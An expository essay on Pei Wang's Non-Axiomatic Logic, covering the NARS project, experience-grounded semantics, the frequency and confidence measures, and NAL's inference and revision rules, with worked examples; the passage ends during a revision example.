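# Pei Wang's "Non-Axiomatic Logic: A Model of Intelligent Reasoning" (2013)

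## What is the book, and how does it relate to Wang's 2006 book?

*Non-Axiomatic Logic: A Model of Intelligent Reasoning* (2013), a book by the computer scientist Pei Wang, sets out a formal logic for a reasoner that never knows enough and never has the time or memory to use everything it does know. In Non-Axiomatic Logic (NAL), every belief rests on past evidence, carries a measure of that evidence, and can change when more arrives. NAL therefore has no axioms in the sense of ordinary formal logic, which derives theorems from statements whose truth nobody may question.

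NAL is part of the Non-Axiomatic Reasoning System (NARS), an AI system that Wang hopes will lead to a general-purpose "thinking machine". Wang's short introduction to the project, *A Logical Model of Intelligence* (2025), divides NARS into a logic part and a control part. The logic part, which is the subject of the 2013 book, consists of a formal language called Narsese, a theory of what its sentences mean, and rules for deriving new sentences from old ones. The control part stores beliefs and selects which to combine next.

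The book's ideas go back to the 1980s, when Wang worked out an early version in a master's thesis at Peking University. Wang then joined a team translating Douglas Hofstadter's *Gödel, Escher, Bach* into Chinese and wrote to Hofstadter, who arranged a place for Wang in a research group at Indiana University. Wang completed a doctorate on NARS in 1995. Wang's *Curriculum Vitae* then lists several years in industry, including time at the start-up Webmind, and a teaching post at Temple University in Philadelphia from 2001.

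In the acknowledgments of *Rigid Flexibility* (2006), Wang recalls working for more than twenty years without major signs of acceptance from AI researchers, and says several publishers turned the manuscript down. By contrast, K. K. Phua, the chairman of World Scientific, invited Wang to write the 2013 book and suggested the form of lecture notes. Wang wrote it during a sabbatical and taught from the drafts in Beijing and Reykjavik in 2012.

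### Intelligence as coping with too little

Wang proposed in 2006 that intelligence is an information system's ability "to adapt to its environment" when it has too little knowledge and too few resources for its tasks. This defines intelligence by the conditions under which a system works, whereas most AI researchers define it by what a system can do, typically by its ability to solve problems that only people could solve before.

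By adaptation, Wang means changing behaviour according to experience, on the assumption that the future will resemble the past. The assumption can fail, but Wang argues that a system that has to predict has no other basis for prediction. Adaptation is useful when events are mostly predictable, with occasional exceptions. In an environment that never changes, a machine built specifically for the task does better, and in a completely random one nothing helps.

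The other half of the definition, which the NARS literature abbreviates as AIKR (the assumption of insufficient knowledge and resources), comes down to three demands. Wang, Li and Hammer (2018), in *Self in NARS, an AGI System*, state them as follows:

- Finite: the system works with a constant amount of processing speed and storage.
- Real-time: problems can appear at any moment, and a solution may lose value as time passes.
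- Open: the system accepts data and problems of any content, provided that its language can express them.

Each demand rules out a familiar kind of model or program. Theoretical models such as the Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer, don't account for tasks that need more time or memory than the machine has. Most real-time software treats time pressure only as a set of deadlines. Most reasoning programs restrict their input, for example by not allowing a new fact to contradict an old one.

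The insufficiency is relative to the problems at hand. Every computer is limited, but designers usually assume that the limits won't cause problems, and when they do, the program stops and waits for a human. Wang wants the system to treat such situations as normal and keep working when a new fact arrives while memory is full, a report contradicts an existing belief, or someone asks a question that the system's knowledge can't answer with certainty.

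The definition has some odd consequences, which Wang accepts. Calling a program "unintelligent" is no longer a criticism. For adding two numbers, an unintelligent program that always gets the sum right is better than an intelligent one that might not. A freshly started NARS would count as intelligent although it can do almost nothing, since all its skills have to come from experience (Wang compares it to a baby). Because its experience would differ so much from a human's, Wang does not promise that it would pass a Turing test, in which a machine tries to pass for a person in conversation.

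### Why axioms suit mathematics and little else

Wang describes what a reasoning system could look like if its knowledge and resources were sufficient, and calls such a system "pure-axiomatic". It starts with everything it needs to know, as a set of axioms that are true and stay true. Its rules guarantee a correct answer to every legitimate question. Its memory holds all the axioms and intermediate results, and some algorithm completes any inference fast enough for whoever is asking. Leibniz, Boole and Hilbert all dreamed of such a system.

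Mathematics can come close to this, because mathematicians idealise their questions until revision and deadlines no longer matter. Wang thinks logicians then went wrong by taking mathematics as the model for reasoning in general. He traces the history in *A Unified Model of Reasoning and Learning* (Wang, 2021). Aristotle meant the syllogism as a guide to thinking and debating on any subject. Frege, and later Whitehead and Russell, built modern logic to give mathematics a secure foundation, and proving theorems became the standard case of reasoning. AI researchers inherited that logic and applied it to medical expertise, common sense and encyclopedic knowledge, where hardly anything is certain enough to serve as an axiom.

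World Scientific's description of *Non-Axiomatic Logic* presents the book as a return to the original aim of logic, the regularity in actual human thinking. Wang's position in 2006 was a little more guarded. He presented NAL as a normative theory of how a reasoner with insufficient knowledge and resources should infer, not as a description of how people do infer. He expected the two to be similar only because human minds evolved under the same constraints.

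Many logicians have seen that classical logic fits everyday reasoning badly and have repaired it. Wang groups its faults into four kinds. Everyday statements are rarely just true or false, so probabilistic and fuzzy logics use degrees. New evidence can overturn a conclusion, so non-monotonic logics allow conclusions to be withdrawn. People also reason by induction (generalising from cases), abduction (inferring an explanation) and analogy, whose conclusions go beyond their premises, and inductive logics try to account for some of this reasoning. Finally, classical logic counts "if P then Q" as true in many cases where P and Q are unrelated, which relevance logic forbids.

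Wang thinks that fixing logic one fault at a time is not enough. For example, from "birds normally fly" and "Tweety is a bird", a non-monotonic logic concludes that Tweety flies, and it drops the conclusion on learning that Tweety is a penguin. This is an improvement, but the logic usually still can't revise the general rule about birds or the facts about Tweety, and it doesn't account for time pressure. Wang calls such systems "semi-axiomatic" because they drop the assumption of sufficient knowledge and resources in one place and keep it everywhere else.

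Wang's online book *A General Theory of Intelligence* has the fullest case against patching. Wang grants that scientists normally do well to split a large problem and solve the pieces separately, but he argues that this problem is an exception for two reasons. First, the repaired logics do not combine, because each depends on its own special assumptions about the environment, and different parts of a single repaired system may even rely on different ideas of what makes an inference valid. Second, all the faults come from the shortage of knowledge and resources, so it should be easier to deal with them together.

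The first reason explains well enough why nobody has simply combined the existing logics. The second is weaker, because problems that share a cause can still need separate solutions. Whether one set of rules can handle uncertainty, revision, induction and relevance at once can only be judged by examining the rules, which take up most of the book. Part of the argument also rests on Wang's definition of intelligence, under which a pure-axiomatic system is not intelligent at all, however much it can prove. Someone who measures intelligence by results has no reason to accept that definition.

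Wang argues that the inference rules of NARS are not axioms, even though they and its grammar never change while it runs. The rules belong to the designer's description of the system (the meta-level), while the system's beliefs about the world (the object level) all remain open to revision. For the same reason, Wang uses set theory and first-order predicate logic, the standard modern logic, to define NAL. He thinks predicate logic may still be the better tool wherever knowledge and resources suffice, and a NARS that needs to do mathematics can adopt the rules of predicate logic as further beliefs about what implies what.

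### The nine layers

Wang builds NAL in layers. Each layer adds new kinds of sentences and new rules to those of the layers below, so the system can express and infer more.

| Layer | What it adds | Example |
|---|---|---|
| NAL-1 | Inheritance statements, "S → P", read as "S is a special case of P" | robin → bird |
| NAL-2 | Similarity between terms; statements about instances and properties | soccer-ball → [round] |
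| NAL-3 | Compound terms built by intersection and difference | (bird ∩ swimmer), "birds that can swim" |
| NAL-4 | Relations among several terms | ({John} × {Zack}) → uncle-of |
| NAL-5 | Statements about statements; "if–then", "and", "or", "not" | "John knows that soccer balls are round" |
| NAL-6 | Variables | "If something is a raven, it is a bird" |
| NAL-7 | Events and their order in time | "This happens before that" |
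| NAL-8 | Operations the system can carry out, and goals | "Get door 001 open" |
| NAL-9 | Self-monitoring and self-control | Operations on the system's own beliefs and tasks |

Wang credits set theory for layers 2 to 4, propositional logic for layer 5, predicate logic for layer 6, and logic programming (writing programs as logical statements) for the top three. The lessons of logics that try to repair classical logic, from fuzzy logic to relevance logic, all go into layer 1. Wang therefore gives his alternative to these repairs first, in the simplest language, and extends it to richer sentences in the higher layers.

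Wang builds each layer in two steps. He first defines Inheritance Logic (IL), an ordinary axiomatic logic that assumes knowledge and resources are sufficient and every statement is either true or false. He then removes these idealisations, which turns IL-1 into NAL-1, IL-2 into NAL-2 and so on. IL serves to define notions such as evidence exactly, so that Wang can then use them in cases where evidence is always incomplete.

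### What changed between the books

*Rigid Flexibility* covers the whole NARS project. The first part surveys AI research and argues for Wang's definition of intelligence. The second defines the logic in about a hundred pages, then gives a chapter to memory and control. The third and longest, at over 170 pages, compares NARS with Bayesian probability, fuzzy logic, predicate logic, theories of categorisation and the theory of computation. A short fourth part looks ahead. Wang admits that the arrangement is awkward, because ideas from the second part are fully discussed only in the third. He suggests reading the second part quickly and coming back to it.

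The 2013 book presents the logic on its own. Eleven of its fourteen chapters build up IL and NAL layer by layer. One chapter, straight after NAL-1, covers control, and the comparison with other logics is reduced to part of the last chapter. At 258 pages, the book is shorter than the 2006 one and more of a reference work. Its appendices collect the grammar, inference rules, truth-value formulas and theorem proofs. In 2006 Wang left the proofs to the reader, saying they were all easy.

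A remark in *Rigid Flexibility*, the 2006 book, helps explain why the logic of NARS came out first. Wang could design the logic while mostly ignoring the control mechanism, but every new group of inference rules forced changes in control, so it made little sense to perfect control before the logic had settled. In 2006 he called the control design the less mature of the two. Because the 2013 book separates out the logic, it contains much less argument for preferring NAL to, say, probability theory. Readers still have to go to *Rigid Flexibility* or Wang's papers for that argument at length.

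The names also changed, which makes the two books easy to confuse. *Rigid Flexibility* has an idealised logic called NAL-0, which comes before the eight numbered layers. The 2013 book calls the same logic IL-1, a return to an older name, since Wang had called it Inheritance Logic in the 1990s. Wang began pairing every NAL layer with an IL layer between the two books, and the pairing already appears in *Non-Axiomatic Logic (NAL) Specification* (Wang, 2010). Wang warns there that the specification's details do not always match earlier publications, so it is safest to credit each formula to the text it comes from.

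NAL-9 became a separate layer in 2013. *Rigid Flexibility*, the 2006 book, stops at NAL-8, and Wang states there that NAL will have eight layers. In its closing chapter, though, he speculates that NARS might one day apply its procedural reasoning to itself, and answer "What are you thinking?" by reporting what is going on inside it. By 2010 self-monitoring and self-control had become the last section of NAL-8, and the 2013 book gives them their own layer and chapter. NAL-7 and NAL-8 were only partly implemented in 2006, when NARS 4.3, the version of the software that was to include them, was still under development.

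World Scientific describes *Non-Axiomatic Logic (2nd ed)* (2025) as an expansion of the lecture notes into a full 360-page textbook, with worked examples, chapter summaries and exercises. The publisher also lists clearer explanations of why the logic takes the form it does, advice on design choices for computer implementations, footnotes on alternative models, and corrections. The theoretical advances are mainly in the later chapters. World Scientific says the original structure remains, but the chapter numbers have changed. On Wang's course page *Self-monitor and Self-control*, the reading for NAL-9 is Chapter 14 of the new edition, which was Chapter 13 in the first.

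## What do truth and meaning rest on in this logic?

In NAL, truth and meaning depend on the past experience of the system that uses the logic. Wang calls this an experience-grounded semantics. A logic needs a semantics to define what its terms mean and what makes its statements true. People use it to read and write the logic's sentences, and to justify accepting some inference rules and rejecting others.

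### Truth with and without a model

Logicians usually define truth and meaning with model-theoretic semantics, which goes back to the logician Alfred Tarski. A model describes objects and their relations in a separate language, called the meta-language. An interpretation links each word of the logic to something in the model. A word means whatever the interpretation links it to, and a statement is true if it corresponds to a fact in the model.

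Wang illustrates the difference in *A Show of Two Semantics* with a flower in a pot. On the model-theoretic account, "flower" means the object it stands for, and "the flower is in the pot" is true if it matches the objective fact. On Wang's account, "flower" gets its meaning from its relations to other terms, such as "plant" and "blossom", and the truth of the statement depends on the evidence for it.

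In *Experience-Grounded Semantics*, Wang (2004) accepts the use of models in mathematics. Mathematicians want results that apply to anything of the right form, so it helps that their proofs don't depend on what the words stand for. But a model has to be a complete, consistent and unchanging description of its subject. A system with insufficient knowledge and resources never has one, because its experience arrives over time and is incomplete and sometimes inconsistent.

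A designer could still write a model for Narsese, but NARS would have no access to it. The model would explain what "bird" means to the designer, but not why NARS treats "bird" differently from "water". If truth meant a match with reality that no later discovery could overturn, NARS could never call any statement about the world true. Induction would also have no justification, because it can lead from true premises to a false conclusion. Wang therefore counts a rule as valid if its conclusion instead correctly summarises the evidence in its premises.

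### A world of five terms

Wang first defines truth and meaning for IL-1, the simplest layer of Inheritance Logic. IL-1 has only statements of the form "S → P", and two properties define the arrow completely. It is reflexive, so X → X holds for every term X. It is also transitive, so X → Y and Y → Z together give X → Z.

Suppose that a system's entire experience, K, consists of three statements:

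robin → bird, bird → animal, water → liquid

To find what follows from K, the system looks for two statements that form a chain, adds the statement that follows by transitivity, and repeats until there is nothing new to add. Here only one pair forms a chain, and it gives robin → animal. The result, K\*, is the closure of K and has four statements. A statement is true if it is in K\* or has the form X → X, and false otherwise. So "water → animal" is false simply because nothing in the experience supports it. Treating the unknown as false is acceptable only because IL-1 assumes that K already contains all relevant knowledge.

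The extension of a term T is the set of all terms x for which x → T is true, and its intension is the set of all terms x for which T → x is true. Together they are the meaning of T. For the five terms in K, they are:

| Term | Extension | Intension |
|---|---|---|
| robin | {robin} | {robin, bird, animal} |
| bird | {robin, bird} | {bird, animal} |
| animal | {robin, bird, animal} | {animal} |
| water | {water} | {water, liquid} |
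| liquid | {water, liquid} | {liquid} |

Philosophers traditionally take the extension of "bird" to be the actual birds, and its intension to be a concept or a set of properties. Wang still associates extension with instances and intension with properties, but he defines both as sets of terms within the language.

The rest of the semantics depends on a theorem that follows from these definitions. S → P is true exactly when Sᴱ (the extension of S) is a subset of Pᴱ, and also exactly when Pᴵ (the intension of P) is a subset of Sᴵ.

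If S → P is true, then any x with x → S also has x → P, by transitivity, so everything in Sᴱ is in Pᴱ. Conversely, if Sᴱ lies inside Pᴱ, then S → P is true, because S → S puts S in its own extension and therefore in Pᴱ. The argument for intensions is the same with the arrows reversed. In the example, robin → bird is true. The extension of "robin", {robin}, lies inside that of "bird", {robin, bird}, and the intension of "bird", {bird, animal}, lies inside that of "robin", {robin, bird, animal}. Wang calls the relation "inheritance" because "bird" inherits the instances of "robin" and "robin" inherits the properties of "bird".

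Wang's logic defines terms by their relations to other terms. The cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad objected that symbol systems in general are like a dictionary in which every entry only points to other entries. Wang replies that the relations come from a system's interaction with its environment and are not arbitrary. The arrow that links two terms in a sentence also has a built-in meaning, so NARS can make some use of a sentence even when both terms are new.

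This reply is limited because nothing in an experience as small as K makes a term mean water in particular. If we replace "water" and "liquid" with "copper" and "metal" throughout K, every relation stays the same. Wang accepts that a term can have a very poor meaning at first, and expects the meaning to get richer as experience grows. In *Semantics*, a chapter of the 2006 book, he adds that a future NARS could also relate terms to images, so that "Mona Lisa" would mean more than "a painting by Leonardo da Vinci". But as long as NARS receives input only in Narsese, it learns about the world only through what others choose to tell it.

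### Counting evidence

In practice one term seldom inherits everything from another, so Wang uses the theorem to define degrees of truth. If S → P is true, every member of Sᴱ is also in Pᴱ, and every member of Pᴵ is also in Sᴵ. Each member that passes this check is a piece of positive evidence for the statement, and each one that fails is a piece of negative evidence. Writing |A| for the number of members of a set A, the amounts are:

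- positive evidence: w⁺ = |Sᴱ ∩ Pᴱ| + |Pᴵ ∩ Sᴵ|
- negative evidence: w⁻ = |Sᴱ − Pᴱ| + |Pᴵ − Sᴵ|
- all evidence: w = w⁺ + w⁻ = |Sᴱ| + |Pᴵ|

For instance, "animal → bird" and "water → bird" are both false in IL-1. The extension of "animal" has three members, and two of them (robin and bird) are also in the extension of "bird". The intension of "bird" has two members, and one of them (animal) is also in the intension of "animal". So "animal → bird" has three pieces of positive evidence and two of negative evidence, while "water → bird" has no positive evidence and three pieces of negative evidence. These counts are artificial, since they include each term in its own extension and intension, but they show how NAL can distinguish between two statements that are both false in IL-1.

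Wang adds evidence from extensions and intensions into a single total, a choice he admits is controversial. In his example, a doctor is deciding whether a patient has a certain disease. The patient's symptoms are intensional evidence, because they are properties of the disease. How common the disease is among similar patients is extensional evidence. The doctor needs one verdict from both, and any later conclusion about treatment will mix them further.

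NARS adds evidence from shared instances to evidence from shared properties, so the total doesn't show which kind supports a belief, although the system can express the two kinds of relation separately when it needs to. Wang defends adding them by saying that both kinds of evidence contribute to the truth-value in the same way. This makes the rules consistent, but it doesn't explain why one shared property should weigh as much as one shared instance.

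### Frequency and confidence

The frequency of a statement is the share of its evidence that is positive, f = w⁺/w. Frequency alone isn't enough for a system that keeps learning. Wang (2001), in *Confidence as Higher-Order Uncertainty*, compares a system that has seen one crow, a black one, with a system that has seen 10,000 crows, all black. The statement "crows are black" has a frequency of 1 in both systems, but the first has much less evidence for it.

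Wang therefore looks for a second number that is 0 when there is no evidence, rises steadily as evidence accumulates, and approaches 1 as the evidence grows without limit. Many formulas would do. A natural choice would be the ratio of the evidence a system has now to all the evidence it will ever have, but for a system that never stops learning, that ratio is always zero. So Wang looks ahead only until a fixed amount k of new evidence has arrived. He calls k the evidential horizon, and defines confidence as:

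c = w/(w + k)

With k = 1, the system that has seen one crow has a confidence of 0.5, and the system that has seen 10,000 crows has a confidence of about 0.9999. Wang calls k a "personality parameter". A larger k makes a system more cautious, and he knows of no best value for k.

The same horizon limits how far the frequency can move. If the next k units of evidence are all negative, the frequency falls to w⁺/(w + k). If they are all positive, it becomes (w⁺ + k)/(w + k). These values are the ends of the frequency interval, whose width is k/(w + k). This equals 1 − c, so higher confidence means a narrower interval.

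Suppose NARS holds "penguin → bird" with the truth-value ⟨0.75, 0.80⟩, and k = 1. The confidence is w/(w + 1) = 0.80, so w = 4. The frequency is w⁺/w = 0.75, so w⁺ = 3. The belief is as strong as if NARS had checked the statement four times and found it to hold three times. One more unit of evidence would leave the frequency between 3/5 and 4/5, an interval of width 0.2, which is 1 minus the confidence.

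Users don't have to type numbers such as ⟨0.75, 0.80⟩. The course notes *Evidence and Uncertainty* suggest that they could pick from a set of verbal labels, each covering an equal part of the range from 0 to 1. With five labels running from "certainly not" to "certainly", the fourth covers 0.6 to 0.8, which is the interval of ⟨0.75, 0.80⟩.

### What high confidence does not mean

Confidence only measures how hard it is for new evidence to change the frequency. Wang (1994), in *From Inheritance Relation to Non-Axiomatic Logic*, rejects reading it as the chance that the frequency is right, or close to some true probability. A system that is always open to new evidence can't know whether a frequency will settle at some value, let alone how far it is from that value.

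For example, a system that has seen 99 crows, all black, holds "crows are black" with a frequency of 1 and a confidence of 0.99. If it then moves to an island and sees 900 white crows, the frequency falls to about 0.1 and the confidence rises to 0.999. The earlier interval, 0.99 to 1, was still correct because it covered only the next single crow.

Confidence also doesn't depend on how varied the evidence is. A thousand crows from one valley count as much as a thousand from five continents. Wang replies that variety matters indirectly. If all the crows come from one valley, they also support the rival hypothesis that crows from that valley are black, and the system may choose that hypothesis instead. This works only if the system has formed the rival hypothesis.

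For NARS itself, Wang holds, the truth-value of a statement is the same as the system's degree of belief in it. He doesn't deny that the world exists independently of anyone's beliefs, and an observer who knows more can say that NARS firmly believes something false. But NARS can check a belief only against its own experience, and when it gives one up, it does so because of more experience. Full truth, ⟨1, 1⟩, is therefore a limit that empirical beliefs can approach but never reach. Wang reserves a confidence of 1 for mathematics and other conventions, which evidence can't overturn.

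### Is the definition circular?

NARS receives a stream of judgments such as "penguin → bird ⟨0.75, 0.80⟩", each with its own truth-value, rather than true-or-false statements like those in K. If truth-values depend on experience, and experience consists of statements with truth-values, the definition seems circular. Wang raised this problem in 1994.

Wang answers this by separating ideal experience from actual experience. Ideal experience is a set of plain IL-1 statements, like K. These statements have no degrees of truth, so Wang can define evidence, frequency and confidence by counting them, without presupposing any of those notions. He then interprets every actual judgment as if it summarised some ideal experience. A truth value of ⟨0.75, 0.80⟩ means three successes in four ideal checks, whether NARS got it from a user, a chain of inferences or dozens of imperfect observations.

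Wang compares ideal experience to a measuring stick, whose unit people define under ideal conditions and then use everywhere. He also borrows the philosopher Hilary Putnam's comparison of truth to a frictionless plane, which physicists find useful although nobody can build one.

I think the answer removes the circularity, because the counts come before the degrees. The "as if" reading is less natural for weak evidence. With k = 1, a confidence of 0.3 corresponds to w = 3/7, and no one can check a statement three-sevenths of a time. Wang allows fractional amounts, and the measuring-stick analogy makes these easier to accept, since people also measure lengths shorter than the stick. The reading also depends on k. With k = 2, the truth-value ⟨0.75, 0.80⟩ would stand for eight units of evidence instead of four, so two systems with different values of k would have to convert each other's confidence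 values.

The answer explains what an input's truth-value means but can't ensure that the value is right. If a careless user enters a confidence of 0.9, NARS will treat the statement as if it had nine units of evidence behind it. As a safeguard, Wang gives input no special status, so later evidence can revise it like any other belief.

### Is it only syntax?

Li (2012), at Peking University, made a more radical criticism in November 2012, before the book was published, after spending half a year learning NAL from Wang. In *A Non-Classical Syllogism with Self-control*, Li asks us to imagine a complete, ordered record of everything that has entered the system's knowledge base. The meaning of a term is then just a pattern in this record. Li concludes that the semantics "can be seen as pure syntax", meaning that it deals only with symbols and their arrangement. Li believes that a real formal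 semantics needs an explicit definition in a formal meta-language, and that Wang's can't have one.

Li is right that the formal part stays within the language. In IL-1, a statement other than X → X is true if the system can derive it from K. Logicians normally define truth and derivability separately and then prove that they match, whereas in IL-1 they match by definition. The definitions would work just as well if someone had invented K at random. K counts as experience because of where its statements came from, which the formalism doesn't record. Wang granted part of this in 2006, when he wrote that Narsese is "formal" only in the sense of having a formal grammar.

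But Li is wrong that the definitions can't be explicit, at least for the simple layers. Wang states them in ordinary set theory, and *Non-Axiomatic Term Logic* (2022) notes that NAL is described in mathematical logic. Wang pointed out in 1994 that Inheritance Logic can have a model in the usual sense. His own theorem provides one if each term stands for its extension and the arrow stands for "is a subset of". Then "robin" stands for {robin}, "bird" for {robin, bird}, and robin → bird is true because the first set is a subset of the second.

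A running NARS is harder to describe, because its truth-values depend on which beliefs it has kept and which it has had time to combine. But Li's argument starts from a complete record. If the record also included the inference steps, someone could define each truth-value as a function of that record, the kind of explicit definition Li says is impossible.

Li has doubts about Tarski's semantics too, because logicians build their models in set theory, which is itself a formal system whose axioms define "set" only implicitly. This point is reasonable, but it applies to formal logic in general, so it gives no special reason to reject NAL.

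Li also suggests that NAL, viewed over its whole lifetime, is a sequence of axiomatic systems, one for each moment. One can describe it that way, but the interesting question is how each system turns into the next, which NAL's rules for revising beliefs, rather than axioms, are meant to explain.

Another complaint is that Wang proves theorems about the logic and then lets NARS use them with the truth-value ⟨1, 1⟩. Li compares this to stealing, because NARS hasn't derived the theorems itself and no procedure determines which ones to include. The theorems work more like built-in rules, so they don't make the system's beliefs about the world axiomatic. But Li is right that the designer deserves the credit for this part of the reasoning.

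Li's own replacement has a problem at the same point. It interprets "S → P ⟨f, c⟩" as saying that S is a subset of P to the degree ⟨f, c⟩, but the truth-value formulas determine that degree, rather than the members of the sets. This does little more than restate the sentence, while Wang's definition at least specifies what to count. Li calls the semantics semi-formal and leaves completing it, and proving the rules sound, for later work.

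## How does the logic draw, merge and choose conclusions?

IL-1 has a single inference rule, which chains "robin → bird" and "bird → animal" into "robin → animal". NAL-1 keeps that rule as deduction and adds several others that are invalid in a true-or-false logic. Most of them take two premises that share a term and link the other two terms. Revision merges evidence about the same statement, and choice picks an answer from competing beliefs.

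### Deduction turned around

The philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce found a neat way to relate deduction, abduction and induction, which Wang adopted for NAL. Start with a deduction and swap its conclusion with one of its premises. Depending on the premise, the result is abduction or induction:

| | Deduction | Abduction | Induction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Premise | bird → animal | bird → animal | robin → animal |
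| Premise | robin → bird | robin → animal | robin → bird |
| Conclusion | robin → animal | robin → bird | bird → animal |

The abduction yields the guess that robins are birds, because robins have a property that birds have. The induction yields the guess that birds are animals, because one kind of bird is an animal.

Both guesses happen to be right, but the same patterns can also produce false conclusions. From "bird → animal" and "tiger → animal", abduction concludes "tiger → bird", an inference that is a fallacy in classical logic. Wang allows the step because the conclusion comes with a truth-value, which indicates that there is at most one piece of evidence for tigers being birds, and later evidence can easily outweigh that.

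### From true-or-false to numbers

Each rule needs a function that works out the conclusion's truth-value from those of the premises, ⟨f₁, c₁⟩ and ⟨f₂, c₂⟩. In *The Core Logic*, the chapter of the 2006 book that defines NAL-1, Wang builds most of these functions by one method. He first pretends that every number is either 0 or 1 and works out when the conclusion should get a 1. He writes the answer with "and", "or" and "not", preferring simple expressions that have a natural interpretation. Then he lets the numbers take any value from 0 to 1 by replacing the three words with arithmetic:

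- not(x) = 1 − x
- and(x, y) = xy
- or(x, y) = x + y − xy

A deductive conclusion should have frequency 1 only if both premises do, and confidence 1 only if both premises are ⟨1, 1⟩. So f = and(f₁, f₂) and c = and(f₁, f₂, c₁, c₂), which gives:

f = f₁f₂ and c = f₁f₂c₁c₂

If both premises are ⟨1, 0.9⟩, "robin → animal" gets ⟨1, 0.81⟩.

Fuzzy logic often extends "and" by taking the smaller of the two numbers, so and(0.5, 0.6) equals and(0.5, 0.9), but Wang wants any increase in an input to increase the result. Taking the smaller number would also give a chain of twenty premises, all ⟨1, 0.9⟩, a final confidence of 0.9, whereas multiplication reduces it to 0.12.

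Multiplying makes sense only if the four numbers are independent, which for Wang means that knowing three of them does not limit the fourth. He therefore requires the two premises to have separate evidential bases. The formulas resemble those for independent probabilities, but Wang does not interpret f and c as probabilities. He calls the functions the best available so far, but does not claim to have proved them correct and expects that some may change.

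Deduction in NAL-1 can't produce a negative conclusion. If either premise has a frequency of 0, the conclusion has a confidence of 0, so the system gains no information. This is sensible because "tigers are not birds" and "birds are animals" leave open whether tigers are animals. It is also sensible when the more general premise is false. "Animals are birds" is false and "robins are animals" is true, yet robins are birds.

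But people do reason from "penguins don't fly" to the conclusion that a particular penguin doesn't fly. NARS needs the "if–then" statements of NAL-5 to do this. *Higher-Order Inference*, another chapter of the 2006 book, treats the denial of "if it is a penguin, it flies" as equivalent to "if it is a penguin, it does not fly". Deduction can use the second version as a positive premise.

### Why induction and abduction stay weak

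Induction goes from M → P and M → S to S → P. To find its function, Wang returns to the definition of evidence, in which a shared instance M counts as one piece. Suppose again that every number is 0 or 1, and take "birds fly" as the conclusion. Robins are birds and fly, so "robin" is positive evidence. Penguins are birds but don't fly, so "penguin" is negative evidence. Tigers aren't birds, so "tiger" is no evidence either way. The amount of evidence therefore depends on whether M is an S, while f₁ determines whether the evidence is positive:

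f = f₁ and w = f₂c₁c₂

Abduction goes from P → M and S → M to S → P, and it is the mirror image of induction, with a shared property in place of a shared instance. M counts as evidence only if it is a property of P, and the evidence is positive if S has the property too:

f = f₂ and w = f₁c₁c₂

The confidence in both cases is w/(w + k). Since w is a product of numbers no greater than 1, it can't exceed 1, and the confidence can't exceed 1/(1 + k), which is 0.5 when k = 1. With k = 1, two premises at ⟨1, 0.9⟩ give w = 0.81 and a confidence of 0.45, compared with 0.81 for deduction. The gap is wider in units of evidence, with 0.81 units in these cases and about 4.3 for deduction.

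Although there are millions of robins, they provide less than one unit of evidence about birds, because the premises relate the term "robin" as a whole to other terms. The premises' truth-values may come partly from shared properties, so they don't record the number of robins. Wang warns in *The Core Logic* that it is easy to mistakenly count the instances of M, which is "robin" here.

In his course notes *Inference Rules*, Wang calls a rule strong if it turns into a rule of Inheritance Logic when the premises become certain, and weak if it doesn't. Of the NAL-1 rules that draw new conclusions, only deduction is strong. This resembles the traditional distinction between deductive and inductive reasoning, but it concerns only how high the confidence can go. An inductive conclusion can still have a frequency of 1, and poor premises can leave a deductive conclusion with very low confidence.

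The evidential horizon k affects the balance between the strong and weak rules. It does not appear in the formula for deduction, but raising k from 1 to 10 lowers the confidence limit for the weak rules from 0.5 to 0.09. A system with a large k therefore relies mostly on deduction, while lowering k gives the weak rules more influence.

NAL-1 has two more weak rules. Exemplification uses the same premises as deduction but reverses the conclusion, so "robin → bird" and "bird → animal" give "animal → robin". Here, robins may serve as an example of animals. Conversion reverses a single premise, so "robin → bird" gives "bird → robin".

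| Rule | First premise | Second premise | Conclusion | f | Confidence or evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deduction | M → P | S → M | S → P | f₁f₂ | c = f₁f₂c₁c₂ |
| Induction | M → P | M → S | S → P | f₁ | w = f₂c₁c₂ |
| Abduction | P → M | S → M | S → P | f₂ | w = f₁c₁c₂ |
| Exemplification | P → M | M → S | S → P | 1 | w = f₁f₂c₁c₂ |
| Conversion | P → S | none | S → P | 1 | w = f₁c₁ |

Conversion offers a way to check whether the formulas are consistent with each other. Instead of using induction on "robin → animal" and "robin → bird", the system can convert the second premise to "bird → robin" and then use deduction. With inputs at ⟨1, 0.9⟩, conversion followed by deduction gives "bird → animal" ⟨1, 0.43⟩, while induction gives ⟨1, 0.45⟩. The frequency is the same, and the extra step lowers the confidence slightly. Wang takes this as a sign that the functions were not made up separately.

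NAL-5 applies the same three kinds of inference to "if–then" statements. Implication is reflexive and transitive, like inheritance, so Wang reuses the rules and their functions. He adds versions that combine an "if–then" statement with a plain one. From "if it rains, the street is wet" and "it rains", deduction concludes that the street is wet. From the same "if–then" statement and "the street is wet", abduction concludes that it rains. Induction forms the "if–then" statement itself from "it rains" and "the street is wet", provided that both come from the same evidence.

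### Merging evidence

Revision applies when two beliefs contain the same statement and have separate evidential bases. It adds up the positive evidence and the total evidence:

w⁺ = w₁⁺ + w₂⁺ and w = w₁ + w₂

When the logic merges two judgments of a statement, the new frequency is an average of the old ones, weighted by evidence, and the new confidence is higher than either old one. If one source reports a statement as ⟨1, 0.9⟩ and another as ⟨0, 0.9⟩, the result is ⟨0.5, 0.95⟩. The 0.95 is the system's confidence that the evidence is evenly split.

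In classical logic, a contradiction like this would let the system derive any statement. In NAL, it affects only related statements. As Wang stresses in his 2010 specification, NAL never combines two arbitrary premises, so a contradiction about whether birds swim doesn't affect whether the system concludes that water is a liquid.

A small example combines induction and revision. Let k = 1 and let every input have a confidence of 0.9. The inputs are that robins, swallows and penguins are birds, that robins and swallows fly, and that penguins don't.

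1. "Robin → flyer" and "robin → bird" are both ⟨1, 0.9⟩. Induction gives 1 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81 units of positive evidence for "bird → flyer", or ⟨1, 0.45⟩.
2. Swallows provide another 0.81 units. Revision adds them to make 1.62, and "bird → flyer" becomes ⟨1, 0.62⟩.
3. "Penguin → flyer" is ⟨0, 0.9⟩, so penguins provide 0.81 units of negative evidence. The total is now 2.43 units, of which 1.62 are positive, and "bird → flyer" becomes ⟨0.67, 0.71⟩.

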